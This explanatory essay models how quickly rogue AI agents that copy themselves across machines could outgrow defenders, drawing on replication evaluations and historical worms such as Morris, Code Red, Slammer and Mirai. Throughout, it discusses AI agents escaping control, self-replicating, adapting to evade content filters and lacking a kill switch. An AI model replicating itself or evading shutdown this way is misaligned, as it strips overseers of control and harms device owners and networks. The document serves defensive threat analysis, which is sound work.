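# How fast rogue AI agents could multiply, and how fast defenders could respond

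## What the race is between

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that acts and keeps itself running outside anyone's control. An agent on a single computer is a small problem, because the computer's owner can switch it off. But if the agent can copy itself onto other computers, its copies can make further copies, and the outcome depends on whether people can find and remove them faster than they multiply.

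Suppose a single copy of a rogue agent starts running on a Monday and the number of copies doubles every day. By Friday there are 16, and a network engineer notices some odd traffic. She spends the weekend getting permission to act. By Monday, when she starts wiping machines, she has 128 copies to find. If permission had taken another week, she would have faced more than 16,000, even if the agent had kept using the same methods. Daily doubling is an assumption, though not an outlandish one. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, written for the AI company Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) wrote that an agent spreading across cheap household devices might double in a matter of days.

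A copy is one running instance of a rogue agent, and the population is the number of copies. The doubling time is how long the population takes to double when nothing checks its growth, and the growth rate is the same speed expressed as new copies per existing copy per unit of time. The response delay runs from the first copy to the start of effective removal, and removal capacity is the number of copies defenders can remove per unit of time. The containment window is the longest response delay at which removal can still outpace growth. With a capacity of 200 machines a day, the engineer's team can outpace growth if it starts on the second Monday, but not if it waits until the third.

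"Rogue" is a contested word. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, objected that the agents behind the alarms of summer 2026 had done what their developers trained them to do, inside badly secured test environments. His objection is fair as a point about motive, but the definition used here concerns only control. Defenders have to remove an unwanted copy from a machine whatever goal it was pursuing.

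### What a copy needs

A copy needs the model's weights, the billions of numbers (also called parameters) that are set during training and determine how the model responds to input. It also needs a machine with enough memory and processing power to run the model, and a program, which researchers call scaffolding, that turns the model's text into actions.

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes how the scaffolding works. This program sends the model a goal and a list of permitted kinds of action. The model writes optional reasoning, followed by an action. The scaffolding executes the action, for instance by running a command on a computer, and adds the result to the text given to the model at the next step, where the process repeats. Without such a program, a model can describe how to install a copy of itself on another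 machine but can't carry out the installation.

Much of the scepticism about rogue replication starts with the size of model weights. Security experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. John Thickstun of Cornell University told Gulf News that today's most capable models need massive data centers just to run, and very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them.

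Zhou and Freeman respond by looking at smaller models. In their tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got itself or another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. If a model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run its weights, a copy could download them again from a public site instead of carrying them along. But the small models that fit on cheap devices still make mistakes when they have to carry out all the steps of replication in sequence. So both sides may be right about today's systems. In effect, they disagree about how small a model can be and still replicate competently, and that size has been falling.

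Some agents don't carry model weights. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents that consist of a few text files and an open-source framework, which calls on a language model for its thinking. Copying the text files takes almost no time, but the agents depend on outside resources. If the model belongs to a commercial provider, the provider can cut the agents off once it learns to recognize them. If they all used the same provider, that would come close to a kill switch, a mechanism that stops every copy of a program through one action. Zhou and Freeman stress that copies running their own weights on scattered devices have no such single point of attack.

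### Two ways to get machines

An agent can get its machines by breaking into them. A worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) adds that a worm runs independently, whereas a virus has to attach itself to another program. A botnet is a network of compromised machines that someone uses together without their owners' knowledge. An ordinary worm can enter only the kinds of machine its author prepared it for. An AI agent might work out how to break into an unfamiliar device when it encounters one, which would enlarge the pool of machines it can reach and let it grow larger before it runs out of them.

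It can also rent or buy computing power. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, told Gulf News that an agent could contact a company that rents out computing power, move onto its machines and pay for its own use, after which its original developer could no longer shut it down. Growth by this route depends on money, and the company can end the rental, whereas stopping an agent that spreads through break-ins means dealing with thousands of owners, many of whom have never thought about the security of devices such as their televisions.

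Stolen accounts fall somewhere between the two. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that criminals broke into companies' cloud accounts in 2026 to use their computing power and their access to AI models. Some victims ran up bills of more than $100,000 within a day, and the most expensive thefts reached $1 million before anyone stopped them. People ran these thefts, not rogue agents, but the bills suggest that thieves can use a lot of computing before its owner stops them.

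### Detection, decision, removal

The response delay has three parts. Detection delay is the time until someone recognizes that copies are spreading. Decision delay is the time people then take to work out who may act and whether acting is worth the harm it would do, such as disconnecting a hospital. The last part is the time needed to carry out the removal, for example by writing and distributing a repair or seizing a server. Defenders can shorten the decision delay through standing authority, which is permission granted in advance to take a stated action when a stated condition is met. The engineer in the example lost the weekend because she had no standing authority.

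All three delays appear in the first case that anyone documented hour by hour. At about 5 p.m. Eastern time on 2 November 1988, by Spafford's chronology, someone started a worm on a machine at Cornell University. The Internet then had some 60,000 computers. (The worm now bears the name of Robert T. Morris, the Cornell student whom the *New York Times* identified as its author three days later. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, preferred to call it a virus.)

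People at Stanford found the Morris worm at 9 p.m., and an hour later two administrators at Berkeley noticed it because a machine was unusually busy. The detection delay was four hours, or perhaps much less, because *The Morris Worm*, a retrospective written thirty years later, puts the release at around 8:30 p.m., at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Response delays are hard to reconstruct because usually nobody saw the first copy.

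Before midnight the Berkeley group had worked out two of the worm's routes and begun to shut off network services. At 2:38 a.m. one of them wrote "We are under attack" to a mailing list. Within the hour an anonymous message to the same list explained how to stop the worm, but the worm had so overloaded the network and its machines that the message took well over 24 hours to get through. Keith Bostic of Berkeley sent out a first repair at 5:54 a.m.

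At 7:30, Spafford, at Purdue University, found his machines too overloaded for him to read his mail. He blamed the overload on a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart. At 8:18 he read Bostic's warning and forwarded it to more than 30 other administrators, most of whom had heard nothing until then. His message reached the University of Maryland at 9 that evening.

The repair was not enough. That afternoon, staff at Purdue saw the worm re-enter repaired machines through a weakness that people at Berkeley and MIT had known about for more than 12 hours but had not publicized. In the evening, a researcher at MIT reproduced another route of attack and telephoned Berkeley, but posted nothing. The Defense Communications Agency had cut the mail links between the military network and the research network at 11:30 a.m., and it kept them closed for almost a day. Many sites also disconnected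 themselves. Disconnecting protects machines from the worm, but Spafford observes that it also delayed the instructions for removing it.

The response delay was about 13 hours if Bostic's first repair counts as the start of effective removal, or about 28 if the count runs to the evening of 3 November, when Purdue confirmed a simple method that kept the worm out. Estimates of the damage also differ. *The Morris Worm* gives an estimate of 6,000 machines infected within 24 hours, a tenth of the Internet, while Spafford puts the share below 5 percent. The defenders had some luck, because the worm ran on only two families of computer and contained no code to do deliberate damage. But it also had no mechanism to halt its own spread, and stray copies were still trying to infect machines in early December.

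On 8 November about 50 people met to review the worm. They concluded that it had stopped so quickly almost entirely because Unix experts knew one another personally, and they recommended a formal crisis center. On 29 November an intruder broke into a machine on the military network, officials cut the links again, and two days of confusion and rumor followed. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, founded the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University only after this second emergency. The team was the first standing body for emergencies of this kind, and it later became the CERT Coordination Center. Spafford complained that its charter covered only two of the networks that made up the Internet.

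### From worms to AI agents

The idea that an AI system might spread like the Morris worm, and adapt as it went, took its present form in 2023 at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) dates METR's proposal to July 2023. Kinniment and colleagues called the ability "autonomous replication and adaptation" and split it into four parts. A system with this ability can make money, honestly or through crime. It can turn money or other resources into computing power. It can install its own weights and scaffolding on new machines and improve itself. It can also recognize when a strategy is failing and try another.

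They deliberately left the ability to escape from a developer out of the threshold, because weights can leak or someone can steal them, and they wanted the threshold to still mean something afterwards. The choice has proved sound, because an open-weight model has nothing to escape from. They cared about the threshold because risk becomes much harder to bound once a system can multiply. One then has to ask what thousands or millions of copies could do with years of running time.

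In 2023, the METR team built four agents from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and judged them far from capable of replicating. The team gave them 12 tasks, all of which it considered easier than real replication. One was to set up an open model on a rented server, and another was to write a script that restarts the agent when its machine reboots. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. One of them, told to obtain a particular student's university login with a deceptive e-mail, researched a different person with the same name. The team warned that its tests could not rule out that the next generation of agents would be able to replicate.

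In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a larger test suite, RepliBench, around a slightly different list: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, installing copies on new machines, and staying on those machines. They judged that models posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time. AISI reported that models were already good at obtaining computing power but struggled to install themselves on it and keep their access.

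Those findings are now out of date. Zhou and Freeman report that GLM-5.2 and stronger models can replicate end to end in simplified laboratory tests, and they expected small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if progress continued at the same pace. The tests made devices easier to get into than they would be outside the laboratory. Qazinform's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI* quotes them as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

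By mid-November 2026, no one had publicly reported a self-sustaining population in the wild either. The incidents that caused alarm that year, including the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, mostly began inside security tests (Sharma, 2026, *From chatbots to hackers*). Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of its own models' activity and found four cases of unauthorized access and nothing else as serious. In November, Help Net Security reported that Google had found an AI framework that wrote and launched attacks with no human in the loop, but a human operator had set it up, and the report doesn't mention self-copying. When outages hit Microsoft, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator that month, the US Homeland Security Secretary passed on a contact's suspicion that a superintelligent AI was responsible. Investigators and the companies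 instead found a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

Forecasts differ widely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the whole Internet within six to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's research, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told the same outlet that nobody yet knows how likely this is, only that it is neither impossible nor certain.

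There is probably no population of rogue AI agents at present, but the lack of reports is weaker evidence than it may seem. Anthropic can search its own transcripts, but those wouldn't include an open-weight model running on a stranger's television. A young population would also be small. If one copy doubled every two days, there would be 128 copies after two weeks, spread across devices whose owners rarely check what is running on them.

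## The arithmetic of growth and delay

A population with a constant doubling time grows exponentially, and its size at time t is

N(t) = N₀ e^(λt)

Here N₀ is the number of copies at the start, t is the time since then, e is about 2.718, and λ (lambda) is the growth rate, which equals ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by the doubling time. A population that doubles every two days therefore has a growth rate of about 0.347 new copies per existing copy per day.

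No population can follow this formula forever, because sooner or later the copies run out of machines. Worm researchers deal with that by using the logistic curve. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted one to Code Red, a worm that spread through Microsoft web servers in July 2001. They write a for the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has already taken, and K for the number of others that one infected machine can find and take per hour at the start. The worm picks its targets at random, so as it spreads, more of its attempts land on machines it already has. Each infected machine then takes only K(1 − a) new ones per hour, and the share of infected machines grows at the rate

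da/dt = K a (1 − a)

While a is small, this is exponential growth with K in the place of λ. As a approaches 1, growth stops.

The derivation assumes that nobody patches or cleans a machine during the outbreak and that all infected machines search equally fast. The curve still roughly matched the hourly attack traffic at one site, with K at 1.8 per hour, or a doubling time of about 23 minutes. Code Red stopped spreading at midnight and resumed on 1 August, this time with K at only 0.7, or a doubling time of about an hour. Because the program was the same, Staniford and colleagues inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable servers in the 11 days between.

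For most of such an outbreak, few machines are infected. Code Red eventually infected almost 360,000 machines. On a logistic curve with K at 1.8 per hour and one infected machine at the start, the first 10,000 infections take about 5.1 hours and the next 314,000 take 3.2 hours. Containment has to happen early, when the simple exponential is accurate enough. With 3,000 of 360,000 machines infected, the logistic correction slows growth by less than 1 percent.

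### Removal at a fixed capacity

Suppose that defenders start removing copies after a response delay D, and that they can remove C copies a day. From then on the population changes at the rate

dN/dt = λN − C

The copies add λN a day and the defenders take away C, so the population shrinks only if it is below C/λ when removal starts. By that time one initial population of N₀ has grown to N₀e^(λD). Setting this equal to C/λ and solving for D gives the containment window:

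W = (1/λ) ln(C / (λN₀))

Suppose defenders can remove 1,000 copies a day and the population starts from a single copy. If it doubles every two days, they can shrink it as long as it is below 2,885 copies, which it takes about 23 days to reach. If it doubles every hour, the limit is 60 copies, which it reaches in about 5.9 hours. If it doubles every 8.5 seconds, as the Slammer worm did in 2003, the limit is a seventh of a copy, so the first copy already exceeds it and defenders have no time to respond.

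| Doubling time | Largest population that 1,000 removals a day can shrink | Window from the first copy | Time left if defenders notice at 100 copies | Window from the first copy with 10,000 removals a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 2,885 | 23 days | 9.7 days | 29.6 days |
| 1 day | 1,443 | 10.5 days | 3.9 days | 13.8 days |
| 1 hour | 60 | 5.9 hours | none | 9.2 hours |
| 8.5 seconds | 0.14 | none | none | 4.3 seconds |

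Adding capacity gives defenders much less extra time than slowing the copies' growth. Doubling capacity doubles the population that defenders can cope with, but the copies reach that limit after only one more doubling. Ten times the capacity adds 6.6 days to the window when the doubling time is two days, and 3.3 hours when it is one hour. Lengthening the doubling time from one day to two more than doubles the window, from 10.5 days to 23. The window grows roughly in proportion to the doubling time but only with the logarithm of capacity.

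Late detection is harmful for the same reason. At a two-day doubling time, a population takes 13.3 days to grow from one copy to 100. If nobody notices it before then, more than half of the window has passed, and defenders have 9.7 days left to decide on a response and begin it.

In the earlier example, the agents doubled daily and the network engineer removed 200 a day, which gave her a window of 8.2 days. She started on day seven, so she had just over a day to spare.

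Once removal begins, the gap between the population and the limit, C/λ, widens exponentially, whether the population is above or below it. In the two-day case, a team that starts on day 20 faces 1,024 copies and removes the last of them in about 30 hours. A team that starts on day 22 faces 2,048 and needs 3.6 days. A team that starts on day 24 faces 4,096, and although it removes 1,000 during its first day, the population still rises by about 500. That team never catches up unless it adds capacity or slows the copying.

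Contact tracers faced the same kind of limit during the COVID-19 pandemic, because they could follow up only so many cases a day. *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate* describes a simulated outbreak that tracing held steady until the researchers raised the number of people each undetected case infected from 1.8 to 2. Case numbers then crept up until they exceeded the tracers' capacity and tracing broke down. The steep rise came only after day 100. In another simulation, in *Discontinuous epidemic transition due to limited testing*, testing and tracing suppressed a disease when each case would otherwise have infected 2.3 people. At 2.7 they failed, and the share of the population eventually infected jumped from almost nothing to about half. The suppressed and runaway outbreaks differed only slightly early on, so defenders who are close to their limit may be unable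 to tell from the first counts which side of it they are on.

### Removal that grows with the population

A fixed capacity is a fair description of people cleaning machines one at a time. Automatic updates and virus scanners work differently, because they run on many machines at once and so remove a share of the population, however large it is. If each copy faces a removal rate μ (mu), the population changes at the rate

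dN/dt = (λ − μ)N

In this case, if μ is larger than λ, the population shrinks whether it has ten copies or ten million. Starting late means more damage and a longer clean-up, but defenders can still shrink the population. If μ is smaller than λ, starting early isn't enough to stop the growth. To shrink a population that doubles every two days, defenders have to keep the average life of a copy under 2.9 days. If it doubles every hour, the limit is 87 minutes.

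*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents. In the simplest version of its model, each agent tries once per interval to add more agents and succeeds with probability q. A success adds κ (kappa) agents on average, and a fraction μ of the existing agents is lost in each interval. The population grows only if q exceeds μ/κ. For instance, if a success adds two agents and defenders remove 20 percent of the population per interval, more than 10 percent of attempts must succeed for the population to grow. Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and don't offer it for precise predictions.

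Even when removals rise in proportion to the population, they can be far too slow. The Code Red worm had been doubling every 23 minutes, but *Internet Quarantine*, by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, notes that most hosts took 16 days to fix the vulnerability it exploited, and that thousands still had it after six weeks.

A real response would probably combine automatic and manual removal, since automatic cleaning reaches some machines and people have to deal with the rest. If automatic cleaning runs from the start, the window formula still holds with λ − μ in place of λ. Suppose a population would double every two days if left alone, but automatic cleaning removes copies at half the rate new ones appear. The population then doubles every four days, and the window with 1,000 manual removals a day grows from 23 days to 50. Automatic cleaning can therefore give people almost four more weeks even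 when it is too weak to stop an outbreak by itself.

### Luck at the start

These formulas treat the population as a smooth quantity, which is reasonable for 1,000 copies but not for one. A single copy might crash, or its machine's owner might reinstall the operating system, before it copies itself. To describe the start of an epidemic, epidemiologists often use branching processes, which track each individual and treat what happens to it as random. *Branching Processes* (Jacob, 2010) reviews these models.

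In the simplest case, each copy replicates at rate λ and disappears at rate μ, with λ greater than μ. Call the probability that one copy's whole line of descendants eventually dies out x. The first thing that happens to the copy is its removal with probability μ/(λ + μ), and then the line has ended. Otherwise it replicates, which leaves two copies, and both of their lines have to die out independently. Therefore

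x = μ/(λ + μ) + x² λ/(λ + μ)

This equation has two solutions, x = 1 and x = μ/λ, and the second is the correct one when λ is greater than μ. For j copies, the probability is (μ/λ)^j, a standard result that *Advancing Mathematical Epidemiology and Chemical Reaction Network Theory via Synergies Between Them* also gives.

If a copy replicates once every two days on average and disappears at half that rate, its line has an even chance of dying out. With ten copies, the chance that all the lines die out is about one in a thousand. The copies are therefore likely to die out by chance only at the beginning, when defenders probably don't know that anything is happening.

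Under these assumptions, half of all escaped copies would leave no lasting population, even though the agent was fully capable of sustaining one. A few failed escapes are therefore weak evidence of safety. *Infectious disease outbreak controllability* (Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction for diseases between outbreaks that fade out by chance and outbreaks that people have brought under control.

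The lines that survive also tend to be those that grew quickly at first. If half of all lines die out, the surviving populations end up about twice as large as the average, because the average includes the lines that died. Defenders then have one doubling time less to respond. Moore and colleagues ran 100 simulations of a worm like Code Red. After four hours, it had infected 55 percent of vulnerable machines on average, and at most 80 percent in 95 of the 100 runs. They advised against designing defenses for the average outbreak, because such defenses would regularly fail.

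### Copying before recognition

So far the response delay has been a single number for the whole outbreak. When defenders have to find copies one at a time, each copy also has its own delay between its start and its removal, and it can replicate throughout that time.

Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, worked out what this means for diseases. They start from R₀, the number of people whom one infected person would infect if nobody were immune and nobody intervened. To this they add θ (theta), the proportion of those infections that happen before the infected person has symptoms, or without any symptoms at all. Suppose that doctors isolate every patient perfectly as soon as symptoms appear. Each patient has by then infected θR₀ others, and the outbreak dies out only if that number is below 1. Isolation alone can therefore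 work only if

θ < 1/R₀

If isolation prevents only a fraction ε (epsilon) of the later infections, the condition becomes R₀(1 − ε + εθ) < 1.

SARS, which killed at least 800 people in the 2003 outbreak, meets the first condition. Fraser and colleagues cite an R₀ of 2 to 4 for Hong Kong and put θ below 11 percent, so a patient isolated at the first symptoms infects at most 0.44 others. But if isolation is only 75 percent effective, each patient could infect 1.33 others at an R₀ of 4, and the outbreak would grow. For smallpox, with an R₀ of up to 10 and θ of up to 20 percent, even perfect isolation might not be enough, in which case health workers would also have to trace and quarantine contacts. HIV is less contagious than smallpox, with an R₀ of at most about 5, but it was much harder to control because more than 80 percent of transmission happens before symptoms. Fraser and colleagues conclude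 that contact tracing and changes in patients' behavior would have done little to control the early pandemic.

The virus that causes COVID-19 is still circulating, and Thompson and colleagues name transmission by people without symptoms as a key reason. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* applies the same threshold to this virus. If the hidden share of transmission exceeds 1/R₀, isolating people with clear symptoms can't control the outbreak by itself, even if the isolation is perfect and immediate.

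For a rogue agent, a symptom is anything that lets a defender recognize a copy, such as unusual network traffic. R₀ is the number of further copies that one copy would make if nobody interfered. Whatever R₀ is, defenders who remove copies individually have to reach the average copy before it makes another. Any delay between recognizing a copy and removing it also counts, just as Fraser and colleagues include delays in isolating a patient in θ. A slow agent that shows no symptoms until it has copied itself several times resembles HIV more than SARS, so a slow agent isn't necessarily easier to contain than a fast one.

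In simulations by Moore and colleagues, defenders had much more time to respond when they didn't have to deal with copies individually. The simulations compared two defenses against a worm like Code Red, under the generous assumption that every machine on the Internet took part in the defense. The first blocked infected machines individually, by network address. To keep the worm to 1 percent of vulnerable machines for 24 hours, it had to block each machine within 20 minutes of infection. An infected machine needed about that long to find its next victim, so this is Fraser's condition on a scale of minutes. The second defense recognized the content that the worm sent and blocked it everywhere, so detecting one copy protected against all of them, and it could take up to two hours to respond and still meet the same target.

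If defenders accept the worm reaching 10 percent of machines, the first limit rises only to 25 minutes and the second only to three hours, according to a slide from the Internet measurement group CAIDA.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate (2026)* also warns that rogue copies may have no kill switch. If they have none and share no recognizable pattern, the stricter limit applies. For a population that doubles every two days, that limit is 2.9 days per copy, the same as for automatic cleaning.

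### What the formula leaves out

The window formula assumes a constant growth rate, which an AI agent could change by adapting. Moore and colleagues point out that if every copy of a worm looked different, blocking by content would work no better than blocking by address. An agent that could rewrite its own methods might therefore reduce defenders' time limit from two hours to 20 minutes. The pool of vulnerable machines might not be fixed either. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms (2026)* describes an AI-driven worm released in an isolated test network. Individual attacks were fragile, but the replicas kept going back to difficult machines until an attempt succeeded. The logistic model assumes that a machine that is safe in the first hour stays safe, but a persistent agent might compromise it later.

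Growth might also speed up as the population gets larger. In the second version of Crawley and Tanaka's model, agents work together and larger groups succeed more often, so the population shrinks below a certain size and grows above it. In one example, the population needs a success rate of 20 percent to grow, and a group of 16 agents succeeds only 10 percent of the time. With a weak benefit from collaboration, the population would start growing at about 463 agents, even though no single agent had become more capable. If this effect exists, defenders would have a better chance than the window formula implies while the population was below that threshold. But a doubling time measured just above it would make the remaining window look longer than it was. Nobody has shown that present agents are near such a threshold. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI's published results for groups of agents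 on cybersecurity-related tasks stop at 16 agents, while the company has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematical problem.

The formula also assumes that a machine stays clean once defenders have removed a copy from it. *AgentWorm (2026)* projects the spread of a worm that passes between connected AI agents and can reinfect agents that have been cleaned. Each agent has five active connections, and operators clean 5 percent of infected agents per cycle of interaction. Even with the most resistant model tested, the infection levels off at about 95 percent of agents. The standard formula for such epidemics puts that level at 1 − 1/R₀, so cleaning half of the infected agents in every cycle would still leave more than half of all agents infected. These projections assume an idealized network in which all agents have the same number of connections, but they suggest that defenders could go on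 removing copies indefinitely if they don't fix what let the copies in.

Infections spread unevenly through real networks. As Thompson and colleagues note, a small proportion of infected people cause most of the new infections in many diseases, and measures aimed at those people or places may achieve the most. A few well-connected machines could likewise cause most of the spread of rogue agents. But defenses at the best-connected points can still leave gaps. Moore and colleagues simulated filters at the 100 best-connected Internet providers, which covered 99.7 percent of the paths between networks. A worm that searched for targets ten times as fast as Code Red still reached at least 18 percent of vulnerable machines through the remaining paths, even when the filters reacted in under a second.

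Some copies may also hide. If defenders face 2,885 copies that double every two days, and remove 99 percent of them overnight, the 29 they missed will grow back to 2,885 in a little over 13 days. The Code Red worm came back in this way without any intelligence. Its author had programmed it to stop spreading at midnight on 19 July 2001, and almost every copy did. But according to Staniford and colleagues, a few infected machines with wrongly set clocks kept the worm alive until 1 August, when its program allowed it to spread again.

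## How fast earlier worms spread

The fastest worms on record found machines to infect by scanning. A scanning worm picks a network address and sends a message to whatever is there. If the machine has the weakness the worm exploits, a new copy starts there and begins scanning too. Nearly all attempts fail. The Internet's traditional addressing scheme has 2³² addresses, about 4.3 billion, and in July 2001 only about one in 12,000 belonged to a machine the Code Red worm could infect.

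If each copy sends r probes per second, and N of the addresses belong to vulnerable machines, the growth rate of a young worm is

λ = rN / 2³²

Moore and colleagues used this formula in *Internet Quarantine*. It means that a worm can make up for rare victims by probing faster.

A worm's probing speed depends mostly on the size of its message and whether it has to wait for a reply. Code Red was about 4 kilobytes long and had to open a connection before it could send itself. Most addresses never answered, so it spent most of its time waiting and sent only about 11 probes per second. The Slammer worm of 2003 was a single 404-byte message that needed no reply, so each copy could send as fast as its Internet connection allowed. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports an average of about 4,000 probes per second early in the outbreak, and 26,000 per second from the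 fastest machine observed.

With 4,000 probes per second and 75,000 vulnerable machines, the formula gives a doubling time of about 10 seconds. Moore, Paxson and colleagues measured 8.5 seconds, plus or minus one second, in a preliminary report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003).

An AI agent that carries its own model has to send far more data than Slammer did. Even at half a byte per parameter, a model with 9 billion parameters takes up 4.5 gigabytes, 11 million times the size of Slammer's message. A 100-megabit-per-second connection could in principle carry 30,000 Slammer probes a second, but would need six minutes to send that model.

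Most measurements of these outbreaks come from network telescopes, which are large blocks of addresses with almost no real machines behind them, so nearly everything that arrives there is suspect. The telescope at the University of California, San Diego covers about 1/256 of all addresses and receives about the same share of the probes that a randomly scanning worm sends. Counting the infected machines is harder, because many computers change their address and one machine can appear under several. In two weeks of August 2001, Code Red's probes came from about two million addresses, but from no more than 143,000 in any ten minutes.

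### Code Red

The security company eEye received logs of attacks by the Code Red worm on 13 July 2001. This first version spread slowly because all its copies worked through the same lists of addresses, so they kept trying machines that earlier copies had already tried. On 19 July a variant appeared that was almost identical, except that each copy generated its own list. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy counted 359,104 machines that it infected in less than 14 hours, with more than 2,000 new ones per minute at the peak.

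The Slammer researchers put its doubling time at 37 minutes, well above the 23 minutes that Staniford and colleagues estimated.

By 19 July a patch had been available for at least three weeks, and for most of a week defenders had known how the worm worked. Restarting a machine removed Code Red, but so many copies were probing by then that they infected many machines while the owners were still installing the patch. From 24 July, the researchers tested 10,000 of the affected machines every day. Despite heavy news coverage, only 32 percent had the patch when the worm returned on 1 August, though the share rose to 64 percent afterwards. Staniford and colleagues inferred from the worm's slower growth that half had been patched by the time it returned. The measured share may be lower because some owners had shielded or disconnected their machines without patching them.

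Code Red attacked web servers, which normally run day and night, yet the number of active infections rose at about eight in the morning, local time, and fell in the evening. Moore and colleagues suspected that many of the infected machines were office computers whose users didn't know they were running a web server.

### Slammer

Slammer started shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software, six months after Microsoft released a patch. After about three minutes, its copies were together sending more than 55 million probes per second. Growth then slowed abruptly, earlier than the logistic curve predicts, because the copies had saturated their network links. Each new copy had to compete with the existing ones for bandwidth, and some networks shut down.

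Slammer infected more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. If it had kept doubling every 8.5 seconds, it would have reached 75,000 machines in less than two and a half minutes. Network congestion slowed the worm by a few minutes, but nobody was able to use that time to respond.

The congestion also caused Slammer's damage. The worm contained no code to harm the machines it infected, but airlines canceled flights, cash machines stopped working, and emergency dispatchers in Bellevue, Washington, lost their data-entry terminals.

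Network operators responded quickly by human standards. Within an hour, many sites had begun to filter out Slammer's messages, which were easy to recognize and used a channel that few essential services needed. Moore and colleagues point out that if the worm had traveled as ordinary web traffic, filtering might have done more harm than the worm. The filters relieved the networks but didn't limit the spread, because even the earliest came long after Slammer had infected almost every machine it could.

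In *Santa Fe city government computers knocked out by worm*, a discussion on a mailing list for network operators, one participant wrote that administrators had eradicated the Morris worm completely, while Code Red and Slammer "stick around." By this account, internet providers had come to treat worms as a matter of capacity planning.

### Witty

Computer owners had six months to protect themselves against Slammer but about a day against Witty. The company Internet Security Systems announced a weakness in its firewall products, together with a fix, on 18 March 2004. Witty appeared the next evening and infected computers whose owners had installed this security software.

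*The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) records 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds, far too many for random scanning from a single machine. Whoever released Witty must have had a list of vulnerable machines or already controlled some of them. The worm peaked after about 45 minutes, with some 12,000 machines infected. Mikko, of the security company F-Secure, thought this figure was too low (*Witty once more*, 2004) because many machines had stopped working before they could send much traffic, and others were behind additional firewalls.

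During the peak, an infected machine sent 970 messages per second on average. The formula above then gives a doubling time of a little over four minutes, so starting with 110 machines instead of one saved the worm almost seven doublings, or about half an hour. On those assumptions, it would have infected 90 percent of its victims after 42 minutes, close to what the telescope recorded.

Half of the machines infected by Witty had stopped transmitting within 12 hours. Filtering and cleaning contributed to the decline, but Shannon and Moore attribute most of it to the worm itself, which overwrote random parts of the hard disk until the machine crashed.

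### Mirai

Mirai, which appeared in 2016, turned home routers, security cameras and video recorders into a botnet for flooding websites with traffic. Its copies searched for new devices and reported each one to a central server. A separate program then installed Mirai on the device.

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) gives an initial doubling time of 75 minutes and counts 64,500 devices after 20 hours. The doubling time looks like an average over the whole period, because growing from one device to 64,500 takes about 16 doublings, and 16 doublings in 20 hours come to 75 minutes each. In the first minute, 834 devices began to scan, and within ten minutes Mirai had infected about 11,000. It then took nearly 20 hours to reach 64,500, at almost eight hours per doubling. A defender who relied on the average would have underestimated how fast Mirai spread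 at the start and overestimated how fast it spread afterward.

A two-hour scan from a single address ended about 40 minutes before the outbreak. It may have collected the first victims in advance, which would explain the fast start. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the modest overall growth, including weak hardware and a bottleneck in the central program. Most of the devices scanned at less than 250 bytes per second, about one six-thousandth of Slammer's speed.

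Mirai spread slowly but became the largest of these outbreaks. It had been active since 1 August, but according to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, it became publicly known only at the end of the month. In September, between 200,000 and 300,000 devices were infected. In late November, a variant with an additional way to infect devices raised the total to about 600,000. The total fell again after Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers.

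By the end of February 2017, about 100,000 infected devices remained. The decline was steepest at a few network operators, such as Telefónica Colombia, which lost 98.5 percent of its infections. Antonakakis and colleagues take this as a sign that some operators had acted. Ten networks had held 44 percent of the infected devices in September 2016, so a few companies could greatly reduce the number of infections even though the devices belonged to hundreds of thousands of people.

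### How quickly a defense would have to react

*Internet Quarantine* appeared in April 2003, less than three months after Slammer. Moore and colleagues simulated 360,000 vulnerable machines scattered at random among the 2³² IPv4 addresses. Each infected machine sent ten probes per second, and any probe that reached a vulnerable machine infected it at once. All other machines learned of each infection after a set reaction time, then either blocked the infected machine's address or filtered out the worm's content.

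Every run simulated 24 hours, which the researchers considered the minimum time specialists would need to develop and distribute a cure. They judged each defense by the 95th percentile of its runs to account for unlucky outbreaks.

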